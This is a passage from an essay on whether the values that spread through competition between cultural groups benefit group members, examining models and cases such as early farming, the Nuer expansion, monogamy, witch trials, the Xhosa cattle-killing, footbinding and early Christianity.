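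This is fast enough to have shaped societies over the ten thousand years since farming began, but much too slow to explain values that change within a lifetime. It is also slow compared with how quickly a practice like the Fore funeral rite can do damage.

The values that competition between groups favours depend on why groups disappear. War favours values that make a group powerful, while peacetime competition can favour values that lead to large families. Hout, Greeley and Wilde (2001) found that differences in birth rates, much more than conversions, drove the rise and decline of Protestant churches in the United States during the twentieth century. A church can grow this way without persuading anybody, and without its members being any happier than their neighbours. Members' welfare affects which groups survive only indirectly, when misery makes a group weak, childless or quick to fall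 apart.

### Copying the neighbours

Groups can also adopt a norm from a neighbour that is doing better, without anyone having to die. Boyd and Richerson (2002) model this in *Group beneficial norms spread rapidly in a structured population*. For example, families in a row of villages might guard their herds separately. Guarding them together would be better for everyone, but only if most families join in, because a lone volunteer spends nights on watch and gets nothing back.

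Suppose one village has somehow switched to guarding its herds together. People in the next village see that those herds are fatter, and some of them start taking turns on watch. At first they do worse than the families around them. But if enough people start at about the same time, joint guarding becomes the better choice for each family in their village, and the rest join out of self-interest. People in the third village then see the second village's success and copy it, and the norm spreads along the row.

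Geography is essential to the spread of a good norm between groups. Boyd and colleagues show that if people copy strangers from anywhere in the population, rather than from a few neighbouring groups, the norm can stay stuck where it began, because its adopters elsewhere are too scattered to establish it in any one village. The theory also requires the norm to become common in a first village by chance. In one of their examples, a change in the weather turns a few poor fishermen in a lakeside settlement into its main providers of food. Others start to copy the fishermen because they catch fish, and pick up their habit of sharing work as well.

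Copying favours values that bring success outsiders can see. They can count a neighbour's cattle, but can't easily tell whether the neighbour's daughters are content with their marriages. They may also draw the wrong lesson from what they see. After the disaster of the Second World War, Japan moved from a militaristic towards a pacifist morality. Boyd and colleagues remark that the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway might easily have gone the other way, and that if the United States had then sued for peace, the Japanese might have "learned" that militarism works. Luck in a few days of fighting would have changed what people concluded about militaristic values, without changing the values or their effects on the people who lived by them.

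Groups also don't have to copy everything about a successful rival. Santana and colleagues (2016) raise this problem in *When is the spread of a cultural trait due to cultural group selection?*, using the example of religions that absorb elements of other religions. A people may adopt a neighbour's festival but not its god. If each element spreads on its own merits, it is misleading to attribute its spread to the overall success of the group it came from.

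People who borrow selectively from another group could adopt its helpful practices and leave the harmful ones, which would select for welfare much better than the defeat of entire peoples. They could just as easily adopt a feast without the fast that made it possible. Piecemeal borrowing makes individual ideas compete again, and attractive values then spread whether or not they help anyone.

### Moving to a better place

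The third route is migration, in which people leave a group that treats them badly for one that treats them better. Boyd and Richerson (2009) model this in *Voting with your feet*. In their model, migrants move to groups where people do better and adopt the values there. If locals and newcomers adopt local norms quickly enough to keep the groups different, the values that attract migrants become the most common, though the others never disappear. If there is too much migration for the groups to stay different, the result also depends on each group's starting size, and the better values may lose.

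People will even move to groups whose rules restrain them. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let participants in an experiment choose between a society whose members could punish one another and a society without sanctions. Participants moved to the one with sanctions, where people kept cooperating. Outside the laboratory, many people move from countries with weak law and little civic cooperation to countries where both are stronger.

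Of the three routes, migration comes closest to selecting for member welfare, because people deciding whether to emigrate consider how life will go for them and their children. It doesn't require a group to win a war or impress its neighbours. But it selects for the welfare that migrants expect, and only when they are able to act on that expectation.

Migration favours values that help a group's members only if people are free to leave groups that treat them badly. A serf, or a wife who would lose her children if she left, remains a member of the group that mistreats her. People can also be forced to join a group. The Comanche took captives who, with their descendants, became Comanche within a generation or two, so the group grew and its culture spread through people who had chosen neither. Groups must also admit newcomers. A group that admits nobody may be an excellent place to live, but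 it will not spread its values through migration.

Migrants must also know what they are choosing. Wages are easier to compare from a distance than loneliness. Relatives who have already left may send home money and cheerful letters because they are ashamed to admit things went badly. A country that attracts people because it has oil will spread whatever values it has, provided the newcomers adopt them. Migration selects best for good values when leaving is easy, newcomers are welcome, and some migrants return and describe what they found.

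### A test among Kenyan herders

If norms of cooperation evolved because culturally different groups competed, people should be more willing to cooperate with strangers whose groups have norms closer to their own. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested this prediction with 759 people from nine clans of the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. These four Kenyan peoples live by herding and compete intensely for pasture and dry-season water. The researchers recorded what people thought was right and how willing they were to cooperate with members of the other groups. The more similar two groups' cultures were, the more willing their members were to cooperate with one another.

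The prediction could have failed but held. However, other explanations would also account for the pattern. It is easier to deal with a stranger whose rules you already know, and two peoples who have long been at peace may have grown both more alike and friendlier. The participants also responded to hypothetical strangers, which requires less sacrifice than sharing a real well in a dry year. Most importantly, the study compares groups at a single time, so it cannot show that cooperative groups replaced uncooperative ones.

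A comparison by Paciotti and colleagues (2005) comes a little nearer to that. In a Tanzanian village shared by the Sukuma and the Pimbwe, villagers played a game in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The Sukuma made some of the most generous offers recorded anywhere, and the Pimbwe made low ones. The Sukuma, unlike the Pimbwe, also have an elaborate system of village government and are expanding. One pair of peoples is too few to show whether the Sukuma are expanding because they cooperate, but this is the kind of evidence needed to test the theory, and there is little of it. By 2016 nobody had accurately measured the strength of any of the three routes.

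### The dispute over the models

Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman built models in which culture makes it harder for self-sacrifice to evolve. In their 2008 model, people gather in random groups each generation, tend to copy the local majority, and then mix completely before the next generation forms new groups. A group that happens to contain many altruists does well, but its members' offspring scatter. Altruists are then a minority almost everywhere, so copying the majority works against them. *Why humans might help strangers* concludes from such results that costly helping evolves more easily through genes than through culture.

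Boyd and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject the assumptions. If groups last, and people adapt to local norms faster than outsiders arrive, a group that becomes altruistic can stay that way long enough to outcompete others. They also answer Lehmann and co-authors' earlier objection that punishment cannot evolve unless people learn it together with cooperation. In Boyd and colleagues' simulation, people learn the two from different people. When copying is weak, punishment almost disappears and cooperation settles at about 30%. When copying is strong, about 40% of people punish and 90% cooperate.

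The two sides also disagree about why large groups differ. Lehmann and his colleagues suggest that many members of a group might learn from the same few prestigious people. Henrich and Broesch (2010) asked 146 people in a Fijian village of 210 whom they would consult about fishing, yams and medicinal plants. Boyd and colleagues calculate from the answers that two villagers would have learned from the same person only about 3% to 5% of the time. It is hard to see how so little overlap in whom people learn from could keep four million speakers of one language alike.

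Their reply is convincing for peoples of that size. They concede that the rival models may suit bands and villages, or earlier periods of human evolution. Their case for strong copying also rests partly on research into how innovations spread, and many innovations benefit the person who adopts them. A norm that requires people to risk their lives may spread less easily.

Steven Pinker makes a more basic objection in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012), where he argues that the comparison with natural selection breaks down for cultures. Genes mutate blindly and succeed by leaving more copies, whereas societies change their rules on purpose, and historians usually call an empire successful because it became large or powerful, not because it left many daughter empires. This is a good reason not to rely on the analogy with biology. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that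 some values become common because the groups that hold them grow, attract imitators or draw migrants. People can count all three without deciding whether to call the process selection.

Deliberate design matters more for the question of who benefits. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete, but doubts that blind conformity or indiscriminate punishment keeps their norms different. People seem to evaluate the norms around them and reshape them to suit their own interests. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* likewise argues that modest punishment of free riders can sustain much cooperation by itself. On this view, the idea that punishment can stabilise any norm depends on the doubtful assumption that people routinely punish those who fail to punish. If they don't, norms like burning the village's grain would be rare, and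 competition between groups would have fewer useless norms to remove.

If these critics are right, many norms help the group because its members wanted them to, without any rival group having to fail first. This process would favour members' welfare wherever everyone has a say in the rules, but where a few chiefs or elders decide, the norms will suit those few, and the group may be no weaker as a result.

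## Is what strengthens a group good for its members?

A group can grow stronger while most of its members live worse than their ancestors did. The largest example is probably farming, which has replaced foraging across most of the world over the past 12,000 years.

### The first farmers

Children who are often hungry or ill tend to become shorter adults, so archaeologists use height as a rough measure of childhood health. The 1984 volume *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* reported declining health in 19 of 21 societies that took up farming. *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition* (Mummert, Esche and colleagues, 2011) reviewed later studies and found that in most of them people became shorter as they relied more on farming. This happened in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, at very different dates. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the decline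 to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine, and infections from living in one place.

Early European farmers may also have been short because they had short ancestors. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* estimates height from ancient DNA and finds that the genetic tendency to be tall fell sharply when farming arrived. To separate the two causes, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) compares the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans, based on their long bones, with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to this prediction, early farmers were 3.82 cm shorter than the foragers before them. Later populations gradually regained 3.27 cm of this difference by the Iron Age.

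These figures are uncertain. Only 23 of the 167 people lived before farming, and the genetic score explained just 8% of the variation in height. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for each person's overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, which could easily be due to chance (P = 0.12). They think this adjustment goes too far, because it partly counts the same genes twice. The marks that childhood illness leaves on skulls and teeth also don't match the heights well. Of the early farmers with well-preserved skulls, 14 of 18 had at least one such mark, but so did 12 of 13 people from the Bronze Age, when heights had largely recovered.

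Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues object more generally that reading shorter skeletons as evidence of worse health ignores the complexity of the change in diet and culture. Still, so many studies from different regions have found evidence of worse health among early farmers that a real decline seems likely, even if its size is uncertain. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe and described a recovery in health that took 6,000 years.

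Farmers probably also worked harder for their food. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, compared recent foragers with recent farmers who used only hand tools. He counted the work of preparing food as well as getting it, and allowed for the grain that farmers lost in storage or kept for seed. Foraging yielded about 1,660 kilocalories per hour of work and farming about 1,040. At those rates, a household of five that needs 2,000 kilocalories each per day would have to forage for about six hours a day or farm for nearly ten. The foraging figures vary widely, but most of the likely biases make early farming look more productive than it was. Modern crops yield more than the first ones did, and foragers today mostly live on land that farmers did not want.

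To explain why anyone farmed, Bowles points out that a family could start with a small plot. It gave up only its least rewarding hours of foraging, so a little farming was worthwhile even if a lot was not. In a few places, where the soil was good or wild food was scarce, it would have been worthwhile to grow most of one's food. Groups that did so could spread without living any better than their neighbours. Mothers who did not have to move camp could raise more children. Stored grain and livestock were worth stealing, which gave farmers a reason to arm themselves, and their numbers let them push foragers off the land.

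Farming eventually allowed the same land to support at least ten times as many people, and even slow growth was enough to produce this effect. A group that grows 0.1% a year faster than its neighbours will outnumber them ten to one after 2,300 years. By then its members cannot go back to foraging, because foraging would no longer feed them all.

### Average or total welfare?

Whether all this was good for people depends partly on whether we measure average or total welfare. Suppose an area supports 1,000 foragers, whose lives rate 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and later 10,000 farmers, whose lives rate 5. Average welfare has fallen by two points. The total also depends on the rating below which a life is not worth living. If that cut-off is 2, each forager's life adds five units and each farmer's adds three, so the total rises from 5,000 to 30,000. On these numbers, farming raises total welfare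 unless the cut-off is above about 4.8, in which case the farmers' lives were at best barely worth living.

Many people find it odd to call this a gain, since none of the original 1,000 is better off and most of the farmers would otherwise never have existed. If we care only about total well-being, we should also welcome an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. But average well-being is also a flawed measure, because it rises when the unhappiest people die.

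The answer also depends on the date. The first generations of farmers had shorter children and only slightly larger populations, so they probably did worse on both measures. Two thousand years later, the total may well have been higher, with the average still low. Today most people live far longer than foragers did, and no foraging society could have developed vaccines. If we credit farming with everything it made possible, it has been a success on either measure. But farmers in 5000 BC got none of these later benefits, and heights took hundreds of generations to recover. Competition between groups did not guarantee that recovery, because the farmers would have displaced the foragers even if their descendants had stayed short and hungry.

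### War and the growth of states

Dense farming populations made large states possible, but not every farming society became one. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, tried to find out why some did. They used Seshat, a database covering 373 past societies in 35 regions between 9600 BC and AD 1900. They measured how large each society was, how many levels its hierarchies had, and how specialised its government was. Then they tested more than 100,000 combinations of 17 features of a society to find which features in one century best predicted these measures in the next.

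The best predictor was the spread of cavalry and iron weapons. The sophistication of a society's military technology, the productivity of its farming and the time since it had adopted farming also helped to predict all three measures. Roads, water supplies, food stores and other public works did not consistently predict later growth. Neither did markets, or human sacrifice, which some scholars think rulers used to frighten their subjects into obedience.

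Military technology is only an indirect measure of how much war a society faced, though it correlates closely with a more direct measure. Independent confirmation is also scarce. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat.

The result suggests that states grew because they could fight and could feed an army. If they had grown mainly because they served their subjects well, we would expect public works to have predicted growth. The result does not show that their subjects were worse off, because Turchin and colleagues measured the size and organisation of states, not how people lived in them. For example, a state that adds a layer of officials scores higher on hierarchy whether or not those officials help its subjects.

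Subjects of a large state can gain a great deal from peace within its borders. According to Mathew and Boyd, raids between peoples cause half of all deaths among Turkana men, while violence among the Turkana causes only 1%. A government that ruled both the Turkana and their neighbours, and stopped the raids, would save many lives. The country would also be richer and easier to tax, so peace would benefit the government as well as its subjects.

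Conscription, by contrast, can strengthen a group while harming some of its members. Suppose a kingdom drafts 10,000 men, and 3,000 of them die conquering a valley that can feed 20,000 people. The kingdom replaces the dead within a generation and keeps the valley for centuries. Total welfare could end up higher, since the dead men's nephews may live well in the valley, but the men who died get none of the benefit.

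### The Nuer and the Dinka

The Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, are an offshoot of the neighbouring Dinka and resemble them in most ways. Between 1818 and 1890 they overran large parts of Dinka and Anuak territory, expanding their own from 8,700 to 35,000 square miles. Because the two peoples were so alike, the few institutions in which they differed are good candidates for what gave the Nuer their advantage.

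In *Nuer Conquest* (1985), the anthropologist Raymond Kelly traces the Nuer expansion to bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives to the bride's. Families gained prestige by giving more than the ideal payment. The Nuer therefore kept more cattle than they needed for food, and took pasture from their neighbours to graze the larger herds. In Kelly's model, these pressures kept the Nuer expanding, while the Dinka system stayed stable. Another anthropologist, Marshall Sahlins, had earlier emphasised kinship, arguing that quarrelling Nuer lineages could still unite against outsiders.

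If Kelly is right, the value the Nuer placed on large bridewealth payments helped them conquer but did little for the Nuer themselves. When every family pays more cattle, none gains prestige over the others, but they all need more grazing land.

Reviewing Kelly's book, Schneider (1988) doubts that the pursuit of prestige could drive so much cattle-keeping. He also complains that Kelly's argument depends on the ratio of cattle to people, but the book never gives any ratios. Without them, we can't tell whether the conquest made ordinary Nuer richer. If the Nuer population grew as fast as its land and herds, the Nuer had no more cattle per person after seventy years of fighting than before.

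It is also unclear whose welfare to count. *Tribal Boundaries and Border Wars* (Johnson 1982) shows that fighting along the Sobat and Zaraf rivers gave way to assimilation as individual Dinka joined Nuer society. A Dinka boy whose family lost its herd in a raid might therefore have Nuer grandchildren with plenty of pasture. If we compare the Nuer before the conquest with the Nuer after it, we count the grandchildren's good fortune but not the family's loss in the raid.

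### Monogamous marriage

About 85% of the societies that anthropologists have described allow a man to have several wives (polygyny). Rich and powerful men benefit most from it and usually have the most say over the rules. Yet monogamy became the norm in Europe and then spread by imitation. Japan banned polygyny in 1880, China in 1953, India in 1955 and Nepal in 1963. In *The puzzle of monogamous marriage*, Henrich, Boyd and Richerson (2012) argue that monogamy spread because it improved most people's lives and thereby made societies more successful.

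Henrich and colleagues begin with an imaginary community of 20 men and 20 women. Twelve men marry. Five of the twelve then take a second wife, two of those five take a third, and the richest man takes a fourth. All the women now have husbands, but eight men, or 40%, have no one left to marry. Henrich and colleagues expect such men to take more risks and commit more crimes, because they have little to lose.

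There is good evidence that marriage makes men less likely to commit crimes. One study followed boys from a Massachusetts reform school until they were 70, and compared each man's married years with his unmarried ones. Marriage reduced a man's chance of committing any crime by 35%, and of committing a property or violent crime by half. China's one-child policy, which provinces introduced at different times, left a surplus of men. An increase of 0.01 in the ratio of men to women was associated with 3% more property and violent crime.

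Children also seem to do better under monogamy. A study of 22 countries in sub-Saharan Africa found that children in polygynous families were 24.4% more likely to die than those in monogamous ones. Henrich and colleagues also compare whole countries, using figures from the economist Michèle Tertilt:

| | Highly polygynous countries | Less polygynous African countries | Monogamous countries in the tropics |
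|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 28 | 20 | 58 |
| Children per woman | 6.8 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Child mortality, 1980 | 19.4% | 18.3% | 11.6% |
| GDP per person, 1985 | $975 | $1,574 | $2,798 |

All but two of the highly polygynous countries are in Africa. Their child mortality was much higher than that of monogamous countries elsewhere in the tropics, but barely higher than that of less polygynous African countries. Much of the gap with the monogamous countries may therefore come from other things African countries shared in 1980, such as poverty and malaria.

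The claim about unmarried men faces a more serious objection. Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato (2025), in *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out*, point out that the imaginary community has equal numbers of men and women looking for a spouse, while real communities often don't. If men marry women ten years younger and births grow by 2% a year, there are about 22% more women in the younger age group than men in the older one, before allowing for deaths. Some men can then have two wives without leaving other men single.

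Gaddy and colleagues checked whether polygyny leaves more men unmarried, using 84 million records from 74 censuses in 30 countries. Regions with more polygyny had significantly fewer unmarried men in their twenties in 34 censuses and significantly more in six. In the American West in 1880, counties with Mormon polygyny also had fewer unmarried men than other counties.

This breaks the link between polygyny and crime in most of the places where polygyny is common today. It does not affect the evidence about life within families, although Gaddy and colleagues note that other differences between families may explain some of that evidence. Their model also suggests that some men can have several wives without leaving many others single, but mainly where people die young and populations grow fast. In a population that is not growing, with no age gap between spouses and life expectancies of 45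 for men and 50 for women, less than 1% of men could have several wives without leaving others single. So the harm that Henrich and colleagues describe could appear as a polygynous society grows healthier and its birth rate falls.

Monogamy may also have spread for reasons unrelated to group success. *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny*, which uses data from 29 populations, finds that in unequal farming societies few men are rich enough to support several wives, and that each additional wife adds less to a man's reproductive success. Bauch and McElreath (2016), in *Disease dynamics and costly punishment can foster socially imposed monogamy*, suggest a benefit to groups that does not depend on crime. In their simulation, sexually transmitted infections persist only in large groups, where they reduce fertility, especially among polygynists. Groups that punish polygyny then outgrow the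 rest, and their members are healthier.

Even if monogamy helps groups, competition may not favour everything about it that is good for people. Henrich and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether less conflict at home or more equality between husbands and wives makes a society more competitive. In Tertilt's economic model, a ban on polygyny increases output much more than letting women decide how many children to have. Henrich and colleagues conclude that competition should act more directly on marriage rules than on women's power, though a woman might well value that power more.

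### When does a group need its members to do well?

Henrich and colleagues expect competition to favour monogamy only among complex societies that depend on trade and skilled work. Where groups compete by raiding, they think it could favour polygyny, because men who can't find a wife at home have a reason to go and capture one. Competition between groups would then spread opposite marriage rules in the two kinds of society, even though being unable to marry is no more pleasant for men in raiding societies than for men in trading ones.

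A trading city loses money whenever a trained worker dies or a road becomes unsafe, so its rulers have reason to want clean water, low crime and healthy children even if they care only about revenue. A group whose strength depends mainly on its size has much less reason to look after its members. If each couple raises four children to adulthood, 1,000 people have 32,000 descendants in the fifth generation, compared with 1,000 if each couple raises two. The larger group may take the smaller one's land even if its own members are hungry and crowded.

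A group can also prosper while harming some of its members. Suppose a city opens a silver mine and forces ten of every 100 inhabitants to dig. Those ten each lose eight points of welfare, and the other 90 each gain two. Average welfare rises by one point, and the silver pays for a fleet. Harming the miners weakens the city only if they can escape, rebel or join its enemies.

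## What do the historical examples show?

Arguments about which values win often rest on a few famous cases. Some people cite the European witch trials, the Xhosa cattle-killing and Chinese footbinding as evidence that harmful values spread easily. Others cite early Christianity, the religious communes of nineteenth-century America and the campaign against the slave trade as evidence that good values can win.

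### The European witch trials

For most of the Middle Ages, Church authorities prosecuted almost nobody for witchcraft, although many ordinary people believed in witches and wanted them punished. *Witch Trials* (Leeson and Russ, 2017) estimates that courts tried at least 80,000 people as witches between about 1520 and 1700, and executed half of them.

By then the idea of a witch had changed. Hofhuis and Boudry describe how several older fears merged in the western Alps in the fifteenth century. The new kind of witch was believed to have made a pact with the Devil and to fly at night to secret gatherings of witches, called sabbats. Because the crime was so hard to detect, courts dropped their usual limits on torture. These ideas helped hunts grow. Suspects confessed under torture, and interrogators, who assumed they had seen other witches at the sabbat, made them give names. Since witches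 could supposedly fly, the people they named could live in distant towns.

Hofhuis and Boudry argue that nobody designed this system. Beliefs about witches varied from place to place, and the versions that set off the largest hunts got the most attention. In the province of Holland, people who believed in the sabbat at all imagined a small dance nearby with a few witches, and a hunt there seldom led to more than a few executions. Around Trier in about 1590, a boy claimed to have seen many people at the sabbat, and courts lowered their standards of proof. Interrogators had usually settled for up to 20 names of accomplices, but one suspect there gave 60. Courts burned hundreds of people, including the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials. News sheets, sermons and a manual by a local bishop spread the story, and the ideas behind it later led to hunts on a similar scale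 in Bamberg, Würzburg and other cities.

The friar Heinrich Kramer tried to promote witch-hunting with a handbook called *Hammer of Witches* (1487). He mentioned the sabbat only in passing, although it would have served his purpose better than any other idea. Hofhuis and Boudry suggest that he didn't know how useful the idea was. They also point out that a long lull in trials followed the book, though printers reissued it for more than a century and it may have had more influence later.

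Historians have suspected that clergymen, the rich, men in general and greedy officials used the witch trials for their own ends. Hofhuis and Boudry reply that the persecutors rarely got the victims' property, trials were expensive, about a quarter of the victims were men, and women were often among the accusers. In Trier, the authorities endangered their own positions, and Protestants used the trials to discredit the Catholic city.

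Leeson and Russ think that churches benefited from witch trials. After the Reformation, Catholics and Protestants competed for the same people, and a church that prosecuted witches showed that it could protect them from the Devil. In 1628, Protestants in Wertheim asked their count for more trials because Catholic cities were already getting rid of their witches.

To test this, Leeson and Russ collected records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries, and used 424 battles between religious factions as a measure of competition. Each extra battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8% more people on trial, or 3% after allowing for lasting differences between countries. Bad weather, a popular explanation for the trials, had no statistically significant effect. Trials rose sharply after 1555, when Lutheranism became legal in the Holy Roman Empire. They fell after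 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia fixed the religion of each territory in the Empire and left the churches much less to compete for.

Battles are only a rough measure of religious competition, however. The Netherlands had 54 battles but tried only 369 people for witchcraft, while Switzerland, with a smaller population, had four battles and tried 9,796. Trials also peaked around 1590 and 1610, during a lull in the fighting that Leeson and Russ interpret as a religious cold war. Most importantly, they found no systematic figures for how many Catholics and Protestants lived in each place, so they cannot show that burning witches won or kept any followers.

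The two explanations are partly compatible. Competition between churches may explain why officials finally gave people the trials they had long wanted, and the spread of the most inflammatory beliefs may explain why those trials got out of control. But if the churches gained followers, the belief was not a parasite in Boudry and Hofhuis's strict sense.

Witch hunts harmed the communities where they took place, and this harm eventually helped to end the hunts. Large hunts rarely happened twice in the same place, and from the 1630s the worst of them provoked growing resistance and better criticism of the courts' methods. But people often learned from the harm only after a hunt had devastated their own town.

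### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In 1856 Nongqawuse, a Xhosa girl in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, said spirits had told her that the dead would rise and bring new herds if the Xhosa killed their cattle and stopped planting. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) estimates that about 85% of Xhosa men obeyed. Over thirteen months the Xhosa killed some 400,000 cattle and destroyed their corn. About 40,000 people starved, and at least as many left home to look for food.

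The prophecy came soon after lungsickness, a cattle disease, reached the Cape on a ship from Europe. One chief lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle. Animals that looked healthy could carry the disease, and a herd might collapse eighteen months after its owner thought the danger had passed. The Xhosa had also just lost a war and much of their land. They already blamed serious illness on witchcraft or wrongdoing, so the claim that their herds were tainted made sense to them. The promise of a resurrection also made sense, because it resembled both their beliefs about ancestors and what missionaries had been teaching for forty years.

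The historian JJ Klaas, in eNCA's *Colonial narratives*, argues that the killing was meant to stop the cattle disease. This explanation fits some of the early slaughter, since the Xhosa king Sarhili seems at first to have killed only animals from infected herds. It doesn't explain why people destroyed their corn and refused to plant more, which didn't help the cattle and left the people without food.

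When the dead did not appear on the first appointed day, in August 1856, Sarhili said it was because people had sold their cattle instead of sacrificing them. Believers then stopped selling live animals, so they lost more by obeying the prophecy after it failed than they had before.

Perhaps 15% of the Xhosa refused to obey. Peires (1986), in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, finds that neither the disease, politics, religion, kinship, age nor gender was enough to explain who believed. The Xhosa called believers "soft", meaning they gave way to the common will, and unbelievers "hard", meaning they pursued their own ends. Believers tended to hold on to the old ethic of mutual aid, while many unbelievers were trying to get rich from the opportunities the colony offered. The ethic of mutual aid had probably served the Xhosa well before, but in this case it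 helped to ruin the people who held it.

The Cape Colony gained the most. It gave nearly all the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers and its black allies. Bouch, in *The Mfengu revisited*, reports the historian Lewis's view that hunger left the Xhosa no choice but to work in the colony and accept its officials and taxes. Many Xhosa today believe that the governor, Sir George Grey, planned the whole thing. Grey blamed a plot by the chiefs to start a war. Peires rejects both theories. If he is right, the colony profited enormously from a belief it did nothing to spread, so knowing who profited from a practice is not enough to explain it.

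This case is strong evidence that a ruinous belief can win over most of a people within months. It gives little reason to think such beliefs last, because this one destroyed the society that held it. Competition between groups did remove the belief, but by transferring the starving people's land to a colony that had treated them badly.

### Footbinding

Footbinding lasted about a thousand years in China. Mothers folded their daughters' smaller toes under the sole and bandaged the foot tightly, usually when the girl was between five and eight. Some of the effects were permanent. In *Consequences of Foot Binding Among Older Women in Beijing, China*, Cummings, Ling and Stone (1997) found that 38% of women with bound feet had fallen in the previous year, compared with 19% of those without.

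Gerry Mackie's *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) traces footbinding to the Chinese imperial court. Lower-ranking families copied it because they hoped to marry their daughters upwards, and men took bound feet as a sign of chastity. Once most families expected a bride to have bound feet, no family could safely give up the custom first, as with the villagers who burned their grain, because a daughter whose feet were left unbound might not find a husband.

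Reformers solved this problem by asking parents to promise not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 families in a district make both promises. Their sons and daughters can marry one another, so no family loses by keeping its word, and each new family that joins makes joining safer for the next. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and almost zero by 1919. Emperors had tried and failed to ban the custom in the seventeenth century.

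Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates (2017) give a different explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*. They interviewed 1,800 elderly village women and concluded that binding kept young girls sitting still to spin and weave for the family's income, and that families stopped when factories made this work worthless. If so, the custom benefited parents and harmed their daughters. Binding should have collapsed suddenly wherever enough families joined the pledge if Mackie is right, but faded village by village as cheap cloth arrived if Bossen and Gates are right. The pledge and cheap cloth spread in the same decades, which makes the theories hard to test against each other.

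Mackie expected the same kind of pledge to end female genital cutting in Africa. His theory predicts that either nearly everyone in a community cuts or nearly nobody does. Efferson and colleagues (2015) did not find this split in the 45 communities in Sudan they studied for *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*. Footbinding may have worked differently, but their finding is a reason to be cautious about applying Mackie's explanation to other customs.

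Mackie's account of footbinding shows how a practice can disappear while the value behind it survives. Families who gave up the practice still wanted chaste and respectable daughters-in-law. Competition between nations also contributed to the change, since reformers such as Kang Youwei argued that footbinding weakened China and made foreigners laugh at the country.

### Early Christianity

In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark starts with a guess of 1,000 Christians in AD 40. Growth of 40% per decade would have produced about 6 million by 300, or a tenth of the Roman Empire's population, and 34 million by 350. No emperor favoured Christianity until shortly after 300, so it must have grown for more than two centuries without state support.

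Stark argues that Christianity grew partly because Christians looked after one another. Epidemics swept the Roman Empire from 165 and again around 250. People who were too weak to fetch food and water often died of neglect, and basic nursing could have saved many of them. Christians felt obliged to provide it, even to pagans. Stark also thinks Christians had more children, because they condemned abortion and infanticide, and because women, who outnumbered men in the churches, often married pagans and raised Christian children.

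If he is right, Christianity spread partly because it was good for its members. However, better survival cannot have contributed much directly. In one of Stark's examples, a city of 10,000 has 40 Christians, and an epidemic kills 10% of them and 30% of everyone else. The Christian share rises from 0.40% to 0.51%, a smaller increase than Stark's growth rate produces in ten years. Two such epidemics would multiply the share by about 1.7. If Christian families had also grown half a percentage point a year faster than pagan ones, the share would have grown nearly fivefold over the whole period. Together, these effects would account for roughly an eightfold increase, but Stark estimates that the number of Christians rose 34,000-fold.

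Nearly all the growth must therefore have come from conversion, and Stark himself stresses that people convert when their friends and relatives do. Nursing could still have mattered a great deal if pagans whose lives Christians saved then converted. The main evidence that Christians behaved better in epidemics comes from bishops praising their own congregations. But the pagan emperor Julian, who hated Christianity, complained in 362 that Christians supported poor pagans as well as their own poor, and he wanted pagan priests to imitate them.

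From the fourth century, imperial favour made it advantageous to convert to Christianity, and by the 390s emperors had banned pagan sacrifice. Conversions after that are weak evidence about whether the religion improved people's lives. Its earlier growth is better evidence that kindness can attract people, although the promise of heaven may have attracted more.

### Nineteenth-century communes

Hundreds of groups in nineteenth-century America tried to live together and share their work and property. They give a fairer test than a single famous religion because so many of them failed. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) studied 83 communes and counted the sacrifices each required of its members, such as giving up alcohol, meat, sex, private property or contact with outsiders. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer. Secular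 communes required fewer than half as many as religious ones, and those that required more did not last longer.

One explanation is that demanding rules keep out people who want to live off others' work, so those who remain can trust one another to contribute. Such screening would be just as useful to a secular commune, but Sosis and Bressler suggest that people keep obeying a demanding rule more readily if they think it is sacred. Secular members who have given up coffee, for example, may start to question the reason for the rule.

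Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a commune that survives for decades has more time to add rules and leaves more documents describing them. Survival also measures the success of the group, which may differ from the welfare of its members. The Shakers, who banned sex, lasted more than two centuries through converts and adopted children, and many of them may have been happier than their neighbours. But a member who has handed over all their property can't easily afford to leave, so a commune may last because its rules trap people.

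The study therefore supports only the claim that demanding values, unattractive to most outsiders, can survive for a long time in small groups if the people who join accept the demands. It doesn't show that the strictest communes were the best places to live.

### Abolition of the slave trade

In the 1780s Britain carried more enslaved Africans across the Atlantic than any other country. By 1792 some 390,000 people had signed petitions against the trade, and Parliament banned it in 1807. Britain then used treaties, payments and force to push other countries to do the same. Its navy captured about 1,600 slave ships and freed around 150,000 people.

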